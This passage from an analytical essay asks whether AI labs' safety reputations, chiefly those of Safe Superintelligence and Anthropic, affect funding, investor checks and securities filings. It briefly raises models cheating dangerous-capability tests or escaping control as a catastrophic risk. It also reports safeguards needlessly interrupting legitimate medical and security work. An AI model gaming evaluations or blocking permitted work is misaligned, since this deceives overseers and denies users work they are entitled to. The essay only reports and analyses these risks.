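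Safe Superintelligence raised its first $1 billion that September, at a valuation of $5 billion. Its *Updates* (2025) lists five investors: Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel and NFDG. Gross ran NFDG with the investor Nat Friedman, so one of the five already had a tie to the company.

SSI's valuation then rose quickly. On February 7, 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* cited four people who knew of the talks. Eleven days later, Fortune cited a report of a valuation above $30 billion. In April, SSI raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, including $500 million from the lead investor, Greenoaks, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation*. Excluding the new cash, the company was valued at $30 billion, six times its valuation seven months earlier.

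SSI had the same name and mission in both rounds. If investors paid 20% extra for its safety identity each time, the company would have been worth about $4.2 billion in September and $25 billion in April without it, which is still a sixfold rise. The safety identity could explain the increase only if investors began to care much more about safety over that winter, and there is no sign that they did. Investors may have heard encouraging news about the research, or they may have been competing for shares in a company that few could invest in.

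Gross left in June 2025 to join Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the whole company. Sutskever took over as chief executive and told staff and investors that SSI was flattered by the interest but wanted to see its work through. Refusing to sell fits a desire to keep a dangerous technology in careful hands, but it also fits an expectation that the company would be worth far more later. Gross's departure is a little more informative, because it shows that SSI's mission was not enough to keep one of its three founders.

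NVIDIA invested in SSI in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the valuation or the sum, which Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* puts at $5 billion, citing Reuters. That amount would buy 12.5% of SSI if the company was worth $40 billion after the deal, or 5% if it was worth $100 billion, so outsiders can't tell whether SSI's valuation rose again during its two years of silence.

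News outlets also disagree about how much SSI had raised before NVIDIA's investment. Calcalist put it at around $7 billion. On the day of the deal, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gave a total of more than $7 billion, based on data from PitchBook, which tracks private companies. But the two known rounds add up to $3 billion, which was still the usual figure in November 2025. For $7 billion to be right, another $4 billion would have had to arrive in the next eight months without anyone reporting a round. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by a forecasting company, warns that online company profiles contradict one another and that one total, $14.1 billion, is fabricated. It adds up the three rounds instead:

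$1 billion + $2 billion + $5 billion = $8 billion.

The best estimate is therefore that Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion before NVIDIA's investment and about $8 billion including it. The $7 billion that Globes reported in August 2026 is probably too low for the total and much too high for the earlier rounds alone.

That August, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model within days, but it did not. By November 14, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch estimated an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything by the end of the year, and a 42% chance that it would still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

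### What SSI has disclosed about safety

SSI's fullest public account of its approach to safety is *Superintelligence is within reach*, a page of about 200 words. The founders write that they treat safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together. They intend to improve capabilities "as fast as possible", but want safety to always stay "ahead".

Nobody outside the company can check that promise, because the founders did not explain what "ahead" means. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, names capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and readers noticed when the company changed them. SSI could train a far more powerful system next year and say that safety was still ahead, and outsiders would have no standard to judge the claim by. The promise to move "as fast as possible" would also please an investor who had no interest in safety.

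The founders did not say how they would test a dangerous model, who could stop a project, or whether anyone outside the company would review their work. They have not published how many of their roughly 50 staff work on safety. OpenAI, which Sutskever had just left, began with a non-profit board that could in principle overrule its investors. SSI's founding statement mentions no equivalent and relies instead on the claim that the company's "team, investors, and business model are all aligned".

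Sutskever has said slightly more about the research. He thinks that today's models generalise much worse than people do, so they score well on hard tests but make silly mistakes in ordinary use. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, he explained this to Dwarkesh Patel by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever agreed with Patel that the second student would probably have the better career. He said that current models are like the first student, only more so. SSI is looking for a way to train models that are more like the second.

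This research could matter for safety. Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, and a model that generalises poorly may behave badly in new ones. But a model that generalises better would also be more capable and more valuable. If it had learned the wrong goal, it might pursue that goal more competently in situations its developers never tested. SSI's research could therefore make models more capable without settling whether they are safe.

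In August, Globes reported speculation that SSI had found a way for its unreleased model to keep updating its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while it reads. Some experts expected this to make the model safer, while others doubted that SSI had built a safer model. If the rumour is true, tests before release would reveal less than they do for an ordinary model, because the model would gradually change as people used it.

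### What did investors see?

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that most of SSI's early investors had only limited insight into the company's work, and Calcalist wrote that SSI had "largely asked investors to trust Sutskever himself". Sequoia Capital's public page about SSI repeats the company's slogan about "one goal and one product" word for word, without adding the firm's own assessment. Investors often copy a company's own description, so this does not prove that Sequoia failed to look further, but the page does not show what Sequoia found.

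NVIDIA did see the research before investing, and described it as a new direction for building a "powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". The safety word "aligned" here describes what SSI hopes to build. NVIDIA did not say it had tested whether any SSI model was aligned, or asked anyone qualified to do so.

Everything the two companies have said about the deal points to capability. Sutskever said the research was "worthy of scaling up", and Huang looked forward to new breakthroughs. Levy wrote that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). A result can be worth scaling up because the model learns faster or needs less data, and a chipmaker's engineers are well qualified to judge that. They are much less clearly qualified to judge whether a future superintelligence would be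 safe, which nobody yet knows how to test.

Some press coverage overstated how conclusive NVIDIA's inspection was. SiliconANGLE wrote that NVIDIA had credited SSI with significant research milestones that showed real progress towards its goal, but NVIDIA's announcement mentions no milestones. It presents NVIDIA's access to SSI's research as background to the investment, and readers are left to assume that NVIDIA was impressed by what it saw.

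NVIDIA's $5 billion investment was probably, to some extent, a bet on SSI's research, since that is a lot of money even for NVIDIA. But NVIDIA could also profit from the deal if the research failed. Semafor argued that NVIDIA was in effect paying for a customer, because SSI would spend much of the money on NVIDIA's chips. If SSI spends $4 billion of it on systems that cost NVIDIA $1.2 billion to make, NVIDIA earns back $2.8 billion, and its stake has a net cost of $2.2 billion.

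That calculation overstates NVIDIA's gain from the deal if it could have sold the same systems to somebody else, since it would then have made the $2.8 billion anyway. But SSI was also a customer worth taking from a rival. It had relied mainly on Google's chips until then, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google's parent, Alphabet, had similar reasons to invest in SSI in April 2025. Its cloud business announced a deal that same week to sell SSI access to Google's chips, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

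If the $5 billion figure is right, NVIDIA's July investment supplied more than 60% of the money SSI has raised. The safety label did little to bring in that share unless NVIDIA would have turned down a company with the same founder, research and need for chips but without the label.

### The case for silence

SSI's founders wrote in 2024 that their business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", which was their main reason for avoiding early products. A lab with paying customers has to keep up with rivals' releases, and each release takes time from research and gives managers a reason to rush safety tests. Sutskever's superalignment team had already lost out this way at OpenAI.

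Sutskever's interview with Patel suggests another reason. He thought AI companies often design training around public tests without quite meaning to, because they want a new model to look good when it comes out. The model then does well on the tests and disappoints in use. A lab that isn't preparing a release is less tempted to do this, and may more easily notice that its models don't generalise.

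There is also a good safety argument for releasing early. When a model is still weak, people can find faults that its developers missed, and everyone can learn from them while the damage is small. A lab that kept its work private until it had built a superintelligence would get no such practice. Sutskever seems to have accepted some of this argument. According to FutureSearch, he told Patel that even SSI's direct route to superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually.

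The case for publishing nothing is harder to assess because SSI has not explained it in any detail. One possible reason is that publishing a better way to train models could help careless developers build dangerous ones. Another is that it would help competitors, which would be reason enough for a lab that cared about profit, while a lab that cared about safety would have both reasons. Since SSI works on safety and capability together, it may also be unable to publish its safety methods without revealing how its models work.

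None of this explains why SSI has not published a safety policy. The company could say what tests a model must pass before release, who can halt a training run and which outside experts will be allowed to review its work, without revealing how it trains its models. Publishing this would burden the company very little and would give recruits and investors commitments to hold it to.

Investors may also have limited patience with the plan. According to Globes, unnamed people thought some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, though SSI has not publicly given in. Such pressure would be unsurprising, because a venture fund normally has to return money to its own investors within about ten years, even if a company promises that its business model insulates safety from commercial pressure.

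### Famous founders without a safety identity

FutureSearch calls SSI the purest of the "neolabs", billion-dollar startups founded by researchers who left the big labs. Several of the others had founders of similar standing but did not present safety as their purpose, so their fundraising gives a rough idea of how much Sutskever might have raised without the safety label.

Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab works on AI that people can adapt to their needs. Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, builds open models and coding tools. Periodic Labs, whose co-founder Liam Fedus helped create ChatGPT, aims to build AI that can run scientific experiments. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs to build models that understand the physical world. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable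 Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience. The table gives the amounts and valuations that the companies announced or the press reported at the time.

| Company and round | Raised | Valuation | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | none |
| SSI, April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | none |
| Thinking Machines Lab, July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | none |
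| Periodic Labs, September 2025 | $300 million | not announced | none |
| Reflection AI, October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | early coding tool |
| AMI Labs, March 2026 | about $1 billion | about $4.5 billion | none |
| Ineffable Intelligence, April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | none |

SSI's first round looks ordinary next to these other startups' rounds. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised about as much at about the same valuation, and Thinking Machines Lab raised twice as much at more than twice the valuation. LeCun's AMI Labs is an especially useful comparison because he has spent years dismissing fears that AI could wipe out humanity, yet investors valued it at almost as much as SSI. AMI Labs lists safety among its aims, as most AI companies do, but fear of superintelligence would not have been a reason to invest in LeCun.

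Investors paid more for AI companies in 2026 than in 2024, so a $5 billion valuation was more unusual when SSI got it in 2024. Its safety identity could partly explain why investors valued it so highly, but Sutskever's name could explain it just as well.

SSI's second large round valued it at $32 billion, nearly three times the next highest valuation in the table. But most of the other rounds were first rounds, and the safety identity does not explain why SSI's valuation had risen so much since September.

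NVIDIA's two deals in 2026 offer the closest comparison between a startup built around safety and one that wasn't. In March, NVIDIA announced a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab and a plan to supply it with at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. In July, it made a "substantial investment" in SSI and promised it the same kind of hardware. Former OpenAI leaders had built both companies, but only SSI was built around safety. If NVIDIA published the price it paid for each stake, we could judge much better whether it paid extra for SSI's safety identity. Even then, a difference in price could have other causes, since Thinking Machines Lab had begun selling a product by March and only SSI's founder had helped invent modern deep learning.

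### Companies that sell safety work

The opposite comparison, with companies that have a strong safety identity but less famous founders, would also help. Conjecture and Goodfire come fairly close.

Connor Leahy, known for helping to build open versions of OpenAI's early language models, founded Conjecture in London in 2022. It planned to pay for alignment research by selling AI products. Its early investors included Gross, who later helped found SSI, and Karpathy. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million early on, about a hundredth of SSI's first round, and never raised anything close to what SSI did. Its early funding came before ChatGPT made investors so keen on AI, which must account for some of the difference.

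Goodfire, in San Francisco, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. This shows that investors will put large sums into safety-related work without a founder as famous as Sutskever. But Goodfire had tools to sell, which companies can use to fix an unreliable model or find out what a scientific model has learned. A customer might pay for either without worrying about AI catastrophe.

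In these cases, a founder's reputation appears to matter far more than a safety identity, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. In four of five cases, famous founders without a safety identity raised $1 billion or more, while the two safety companies without famous founders, Conjecture and Goodfire, raised much less. Those two also needed less money, because neither was trying to build a frontier model from scratch.

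### How much can so few companies show?

Comparing a handful of companies can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. If a safety identity usually tripled a startup's valuation, we would expect SSI's valuation in its first round to be well above the others, and it wasn't. But if the identity raised that valuation by 25%, from $4 billion to $5 billion, we couldn't detect the effect among companies whose valuations range from $4.5 billion to $12 billion for many other reasons, even though it would have been worth a great deal to SSI's founders.

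SSI's second round can't settle whether the safety label helped, either. If the label made no difference and each of the six research startups was equally likely to have the highest valuation, SSI would have it one time in six. SSI also appears twice in the table, which gives it an extra chance.

The sample also leaves out founders who failed to raise money, with or without a safety pitch, because they get little attention. If safety-first founders fail more often than others, the safety label could be a handicap that the successful cases hide. Testing this would require recording founders' pitches before investors decided, then following both the failures and the successes.

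The safety identity may also have helped SSI by making investors more patient, a benefit that can't be seen in its valuation. Many investors will fund a famous researcher who has no product yet, but they usually expect to see something before long. Thinking Machines Lab released its first product about three months after its $2 billion round. SSI has published no results in more than two years, and NVIDIA still invested. A mission to build superintelligence safely gives a lab a respectable reason to take its time. A lab that had run out of ideas could give the same reason, and only people who have seen SSI's research can judge whether that is true of SSI.

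## Do private investors check safety claims before they invest?

A large investor can ask to see a private company's accounts, contracts and unreleased technology before buying a stake. Few investors seem to use that access to test safety claims.

### How due diligence works

A venture firm usually hears of a startup through people it knows. One member of the firm meets the founders and, if impressed, takes the idea to colleagues. If they like it too, the formal checks begin. Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, say these checks are meant to assess the startup's potential and verify its claims. The firm calls references about the founders, asks customers and outside experts about the technology, reviews the company's data and models its future finances.

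If all this goes well, the firm offers a term sheet, which sets out how much it will invest and what rights it wants in return. Most of a term sheet is not binding. The firm keeps checking while lawyers draft the final documents, and deals sometimes collapse at this stage. In those documents, the company makes formal statements about itself, such as that it owns its technology.

Investors insist most firmly on rights that protect their money. These let them buy shares in the next round, get their money back first if the company is sold cheaply, and receive extra shares if the price later falls. An investor could also ask for an outside safety audit before each major release. A big enough investor can attach conditions, as shown by Google's right to tie $30 billion of its Anthropic funding to revenue targets.

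### What venture capitalists look for

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. Of these firms, 95% counted the management team as important in choosing investments, and 47% ranked it first. Fewer counted the business model (83%), the product (74%) or the market (68%) as important. None of the eight factors reported concerned harm to the public. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it would not be expected to cover AI safety, but a later investor who used only these factors would not consider safety either.

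A safety identity could still help through the first factor, if investors think principled founders will attract better staff. But that benefit depends on other people believing the company is safe, and investors can judge that without checking whether the belief is true.

Gompers and colleagues also asked how much checking each deal involved.

| Average per deal | All firms | Late-stage firms | IT firms | Californian firms |
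|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to close | 83 | 106 | 59 | 65 |
| Hours of due diligence | 118 | 184 | 76 | 81 |
| References called | 10 | 13 | 10 | 11 |

The overall average of 118 hours is about three weeks' work for one person. That is enough time to call customers and study accounts, but probably not to learn how a frontier lab tests its models and judge whether the tests are any good.

About 44% of these investors said they often made gut decisions, and 20% did not forecast a company's cash flows. Over 90% thought that private companies valued at more than $1 billion were overvalued, and those who had invested in such companies were just as likely to think so. If investors will pay a price they consider too high, a high valuation doesn't prove that they believe a company's other claims.

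### What happens when everyone wants the deal

Investors check less when they have more competition. Fu and Taylor used anonymous mobile phone signals to estimate how long investors and startup employees spent together before about 22,000 American deals between 2018 and 2023. When twice as many rival investors met the startup, the eventual investor spent 13% less time in meetings. If that pattern holds across larger changes, going from one rival to eight (three doublings) would cut the time by about a third:

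1 − 0.87³ = 0.34.

The phone data missed video calls, so some of these investors may have checked in other ways. But busy firms also spent less time in meetings. So did hedge funds and corporate investors, which have supplied much of the money for frontier labs.

Deals that investors checked less had more erratic results, but in most of Fu and Taylor's tests their average results were no worse. A venture fund can accept erratic results because one great success pays for many failures, but one lab's caution does not make up for another lab's disaster in the same way.

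Garfinkle (2026), in *‘A pressure cooker ready to explode’*, reports that in late April 2026 Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to put into its next round. They may have spent longer than that on their checks, since Anthropic announced the round about a month later and some of them already knew the company well. But anyone starting from nothing had far less than the 106 days that late-stage firms usually took. People trying to buy existing shares were willing to wire hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without verifying that the shares were real, so they are unlikely to have studied Anthropic's safety tests.

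Other sought-after companies had little trouble raising money in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the president of Chainguard, a software security company, said it had never made a pitch deck. But not every AI round was unusually fast. Thinking Machines Lab announced its $2 billion round in July after reportedly being in talks since April (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which gave its investors about as long as the survey's average of 83 days. The company was five months old and had announced no product, so investors had little to examine besides the founders and their plans.

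### Where safety comes in

Some venture firms have promised to consider responsible AI. Axios (2023) reported that 35 investors, including General Catalyst and Bain Capital, signed a voluntary protocol in November 2023 that covers testing, transparency and risk forecasting. A draft had asked firms to consider these commitments during due diligence and to encourage the companies they owned to do the same, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023). A firm can "consider" a commitment and then invest anyway, so signing required very little of it.

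Many of the most active investors had not publicly committed to considering responsible technology when they invested. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) examined ten large venture firms and two startup accelerators. Only three had made such a commitment, and only one mentioned human rights. The 12 included Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which backed SSI the following year. Amnesty looked for public commitments, so it could have missed checks that firms made privately.

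Investors can use published questions to ask startups about safety. Radical Ventures, a Canadian venture firm, published a framework in 2023 that covers harmful uses of a product, legal compliance and the evidence that the technology works. The Logic reported that those using the framework decide for themselves how serious each risk is and whether the company has dealt with it. Radical Ventures suggested that the answers could affect a deal, for instance by making sure that the startup has enough money for the safeguards it needs. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) announces a newer set of questions about data, suppliers, users' trust and compliance, but does not mention catastrophic risk.

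The best evidence on whether investors check safety claims is a survey of 56 venture capitalists that Reframe Venture, a network for responsible investors, ran between September 2025 and February 2026. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence (UK Private Capital, *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture*, 2026), although 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially (Fehlinger, *Pioneering VC Survey*, 2026). Only 14%, or about eight people, rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house (ImpactAlpha, *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*).

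These figures probably make the industry look more careful than it is, because the survey went to networks of responsible and impact investors. "Responsible AI" is also such a broad term that an investor who asks where a startup got its data can truthfully answer yes to such a survey without asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Pressure may come from the pension funds and other institutions whose money venture firms invest. In a 2025 survey, three out of four of these institutions were concerned about systemic risks from AI across the funds they backed, according to ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*. About half of the venture capitalists in the Reframe survey expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised money. Institutions can already send venture funds a standard questionnaire on responsible investment, but it is not specific to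 AI. Pandian and Dunbar, who introduced the questionnaire, acknowledged that such practices "largely remain nascent" among the funds.

A few funds invest for reasons close to safety. Ex/ante backs tools for privacy, security and reliable information, and Juniper Ventures wants to make AI secure and beneficial for humanity. To support companies like Goodfire that sell safety work, such funds don't have to judge whether Anthropic or SSI is safe. Investors who care about a cause also may not check claims carefully. In tests by Heeb and colleagues, impact investors largely ignored how much good a fund did.

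At least one individual, Wei Dai, has refused to invest in a frontier lab partly on safety grounds. Venture firms that have done so are much harder to find. The published accounts of the Reframe survey mention no deal that an investor refused, or offered less for, because of safety. Such deals may exist, because venture firms consider about 100 companies for each one they fund and rarely explain their rejections in public. But a firm that wanted a reputation for responsible investing would have good reason to publicise a refusal.

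### A professional assessment of Anthropic

In June 2026 PitchBook published a detailed assessment of Anthropic. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, scored the company out of ten on five measures.

| Measure | What Rolfes considered | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | big business customers and whether they spend more over time | 25% | 9.2 |
| Capital efficiency | sales compared with money raised | 20% | 6.5 |
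| Governance optionality | company structure and who controls it | 20% | 8.0 |
| Moat durability | how hard it is for customers to switch | 20% | 9.0 |
| Compute independence | how secure the supply of computing power is | 15% | 8.0 |

The weighted total is 8.2. No measure covers safety, so a lab could stop testing its models for dangerous abilities and keep the same score until an accident or a new law hurt its business. Rolfes also listed three extreme risks that the market had not priced in: a market correction, a geopolitical shock and a bad stock-market debut by SpaceX. Any of these could have delayed Anthropic's listing.

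Governance is the topic that comes closest to safety. Rolfes treated Anthropic's duty to its mission as a "structural risk" that might affect shareholders' rights and the company's flexibility after listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust mattered because nobody knew whether it would keep its status. Rolfes did not ask whether the trustees understood AI risk or had ever restrained the company. Founder voting control counted as a warning sign, and the founders later kept it on most matters. Axios also thought some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, in which case this part of its safety identity lowered its price.

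Rolfes even said it was unknown whether Anthropic had finished converting to a public benefit corporation. Anyone could have found out by requesting the company's certificates of incorporation from Delaware. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman did so, and Willison quoted the copies he obtained.

SSI scored 2.3, the lowest of the five companies Rolfes compared, and got the label "Distressed". It had no sales, which its founders had planned for the sake of safety.

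We can't learn from one analyst's note what Anthropic's largest investors asked in private. Rolfes was also valuing the shares, not judging whether the company should exist. But PitchBook's customers are professional investors, and it presumably tells them what it thinks they want to know.

### Theranos and FTX

Investors in a funding round often assume that someone else has done the hard checking. If five investors each have a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw and all check independently, the chance that they all miss it is about 3%. If four of them follow the first without checking, that chance rises to 50%, yet the company can still advertise five respected backers.

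At least one large investor in Theranos did not fully check the company's claims before investing. Theranos raised more than $700 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion while claiming to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops of blood, but its own machine could perform only a few tests. Its board included two former US secretaries of state, whose fame reassured people even though they were not experts in blood testing. The DeVos family invested $100 million. At the trial of Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, a representative of the family testified that she had thought a report with Pfizer's logo on it was the drug company's own work, when in fact Theranos had added the logo. The representative had also skipped some checks for fear of losing the chance to invest.

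Google's venture arm sent an employee to a pharmacy to take the test, found reason for doubt, and did not invest.

FTX, the exchange whose money later helped fund Anthropic, had backers including Sequoia and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. Temasek said it had spent eight months on due diligence and reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit. It still lost its $275 million because FTX's leaders were secretly passing customers' deposits to Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which Temasek's review had not uncovered.

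Investors in AI labs trust one another as investors in Theranos and FTX did, but those companies lied about things that already existed, and the right test would have exposed them. Anyone can use Claude and see that it works. No test can yet settle whether Anthropic will keep much more powerful future models under control, and the company could get that prediction wrong without lying. SSI resembles Theranos in its secrecy, but has not claimed to have a finished product.

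Investors in Theranos and FTX had strong reason to check the companies' claims, because their shares would be worthless if the claims were false. By contrast, investors in an AI lab could profit for years even if its safety claims were false.

### Why investors might check well

The best argument for trusting investors starts with the money they have at stake. They could lose money if a lab's model caused a serious accident, led to expensive lawsuits or prompted a government to stop its sales. They can also demand private information, as NVIDIA did before it invested in SSI, and pay experts to interpret it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ many AI researchers of their own.

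Ordinary customers add to this pressure, because an investor who wants the lab to sell to banks has to ask about security. Some of this work also protects the public. Good security makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model, and a lab that tracks its minor failures carefully may notice early signs of a major one.

This argument is persuasive for harms that are fairly common and that the company would have to pay for, because investors can learn from past cases how often these harms happen and what they cost. There are no past cases of an AI system escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, and a clean record so far is weak evidence about models that do not exist yet. An investor who wants to avoid scandal can ask about data leaks, copyright claims and offensive answers. To check a claim about catastrophic risk, an investor has to ask what dangerous abilities the lab tests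 for, whether a model could recognise and cheat those tests, and who can stop a release.

### Who bears the losses

Even an investor who knew what to ask might not find it worth the cost. For an investor who cares only about money,

gain from a safety check = reduction in risk × value of the stake,

whereas everyone else gains

reduction in risk × harm to everyone else.

Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares in a lab worth $900 billion. Each year, the lab's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless and costs the rest of the world $10 trillion. A thorough outside review would cost $1 million and lead to changes that halved the risk for a year. On average, the review would save everyone else $5 billion but save the fund only $50,000, so the fund would not pay for it.

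Together, the shareholders would save $450 million, so they should be glad to share the cost of the review. But each would rather somebody else paid, and may assume that somebody already has. If halving the risk also meant delaying a model at a cost of $2 billion to shareholders, they would refuse even as a group, though everyone else would still be $5 billion better off.

Widely diversified investors have more reason to check safety claims. A pension fund that would bear 0.1% of the $10 trillion loss through its other investments would save $5 million from the same review, so it could reasonably pay for the review alone. This makes the worries that institutions reported about AI across their funds somewhat more credible. But institutions usually invest in startups through venture firms, whose managers earn more when the fund's own companies do well and lose nothing extra when a disaster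 damages the rest of the economy.

Investors have the least financial incentive to check safety claims about the worst outcome, human extinction. If AI killed everyone, every investment would be worthless, so the risk gives a profit-seeking investor no reason to prefer government bonds to shares in the lab. That risk would deter only investors who cared about the outcome itself and thought their money made it more likely.

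## What does Anthropic's stock-market filing say its safety identity is worth and costs?

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. The filing is the company's longest public description of itself, and the one that carries the most legal risk if it is misleading. The financial statements assign no value to Anthropic's safety identity, because US accounting rules don't let a company count a reputation it built itself as an asset. But some of the costs do appear, a few with dollar figures.

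### Securities law and safety claims

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a listing can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left something out. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $50 after a safety claim in the filing turned out to be false, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion, unless Anthropic showed that something else had caused the fall. The law applies to the text as it stood when the SEC declared the statement effective, on November 18, so it also covers the amendments Anthropic made after October.

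A separate antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also covers private sales of shares, so it applied to Anthropic's earlier rounds and applies to SSI's. But investors who sue under it have to show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly, and usually that they relied on what it told them.

Companies are rarely liable for puffery, the courts' term for praise so vague that no sensible investor would rely on it. Shareholders spent more than a decade suing the investment bank Goldman Sachs over statements such as "our clients' interests always come first". In 2023 an appeals court stopped them from suing as a group, largely because it doubted that such general statements had affected the share price.

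SSI's promise to keep safety "ahead" is about as vague. If Anthropic wrote that it had applied a particular safeguard to a particular model, a court could check whether that was true, but opinions are harder to check. A company that writes "we believe our models are safe" is not liable just because the models turn out to be dangerous, but it could be liable if it didn't believe this or hid facts that undermined it.

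The SEC has already pursued false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. That June the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a private recruiting startup that advertised its use of AI, for allegedly raising at least $21 million through false claims, including about its customers and revenue. The SEC could check these claims against what each company had built or sold, which it could not do with a lab's claim that it will keep future models under control.

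Under these rules, Anthropic could lose a lawsuit for leaving out a risk but probably not for exaggerating one, so its lawyers had good reason to add warnings and cut boasts. We should expect the filing to describe the costs of safety more fully than its benefits.

### What the identity may bring in

If a reputation for safety wins over cautious businesses, Anthropic's sales to them should reflect it. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%. This measure normally compares the same customers' spending now and a year earlier, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much.

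A reputation for safety could explain why a bank signed its first contract with Anthropic, but it doesn't explain well why the bank then spent nine times as much. That increase suggests that the bank's staff found Claude useful. A breakdown of sales by industry would be more informative. If Anthropic did much better against its rivals among banks and hospitals than among software companies, which worry less about leaks and invented figures, its reputation for safety might be the reason.

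Anthropic clearly thinks its reputation is worth protecting. Nolan listed damage to Dario Amodei's reputation among the five most notable risks in the filing. Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. It gave no estimate of the money at stake with either warning.

There is a dollar figure for one benefit that appeals to mission-minded staff. Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, and this cost it $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo reported. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Without the donation matching, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion:

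−$0.567 billion + $2.0 billion = $1.433 billion.

The charge averages roughly $400,000 for each of Anthropic's 5,000 or so employees, though the programme is far more generous to early staff. Because the programme gives nothing to recruits who want to keep all their money, it is good evidence that Anthropic wanted to attract people who hoped to give much of their money away, as many effective altruists do.

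It is weaker evidence about safety, since staff can presumably give to charities that have nothing to do with AI. Anthropic also made its most generous promises when its shares were worth far less, so it probably did not expect to pay this much.

A safety identity can attract employees without keeping them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The State of AI, a news site, reported that he had joined earlier that year, drawn by the company's reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving.

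### What restraint costs

Anthropic warned investors that delaying releases for safety could slow it relative to its rivals. As the company grows, a delay costs it more revenue. If a new model adds 10% to sales, holding it back for three months would have cost Anthropic about $140 million in the third quarter of 2025, when revenue was $1.4 billion. A year later, when revenue was $17.0 billion, it would have cost $1.7 billion. A voluntary delay would therefore be a much more convincing sign of sincerity now, but shareholders also have much more reason to oppose it.

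On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

That plan may soon trigger the company's own safety rules. In the first amendment to the S-1, on November 2, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Rijo explained would trigger extra safety rules. Any delay from those rules would come just as Anthropic's research is speeding up, when a delay would be most expensive. Anthropic may have added the sentence partly out of legal caution, because courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem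 as only a possibility when it has already happened.

The cover of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed the day before it set its offering price, describes the company's commitment to safety and its unusual structure in almost the same words as the October version.

Safeguards also cost money by annoying customers. In September 2026, with the S-1 expected within weeks, Anthropic announced that its new models' safeguards would step in 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Axios called this a "commercially friendly note" and contrasted it with OpenAI's warning that its own safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work.

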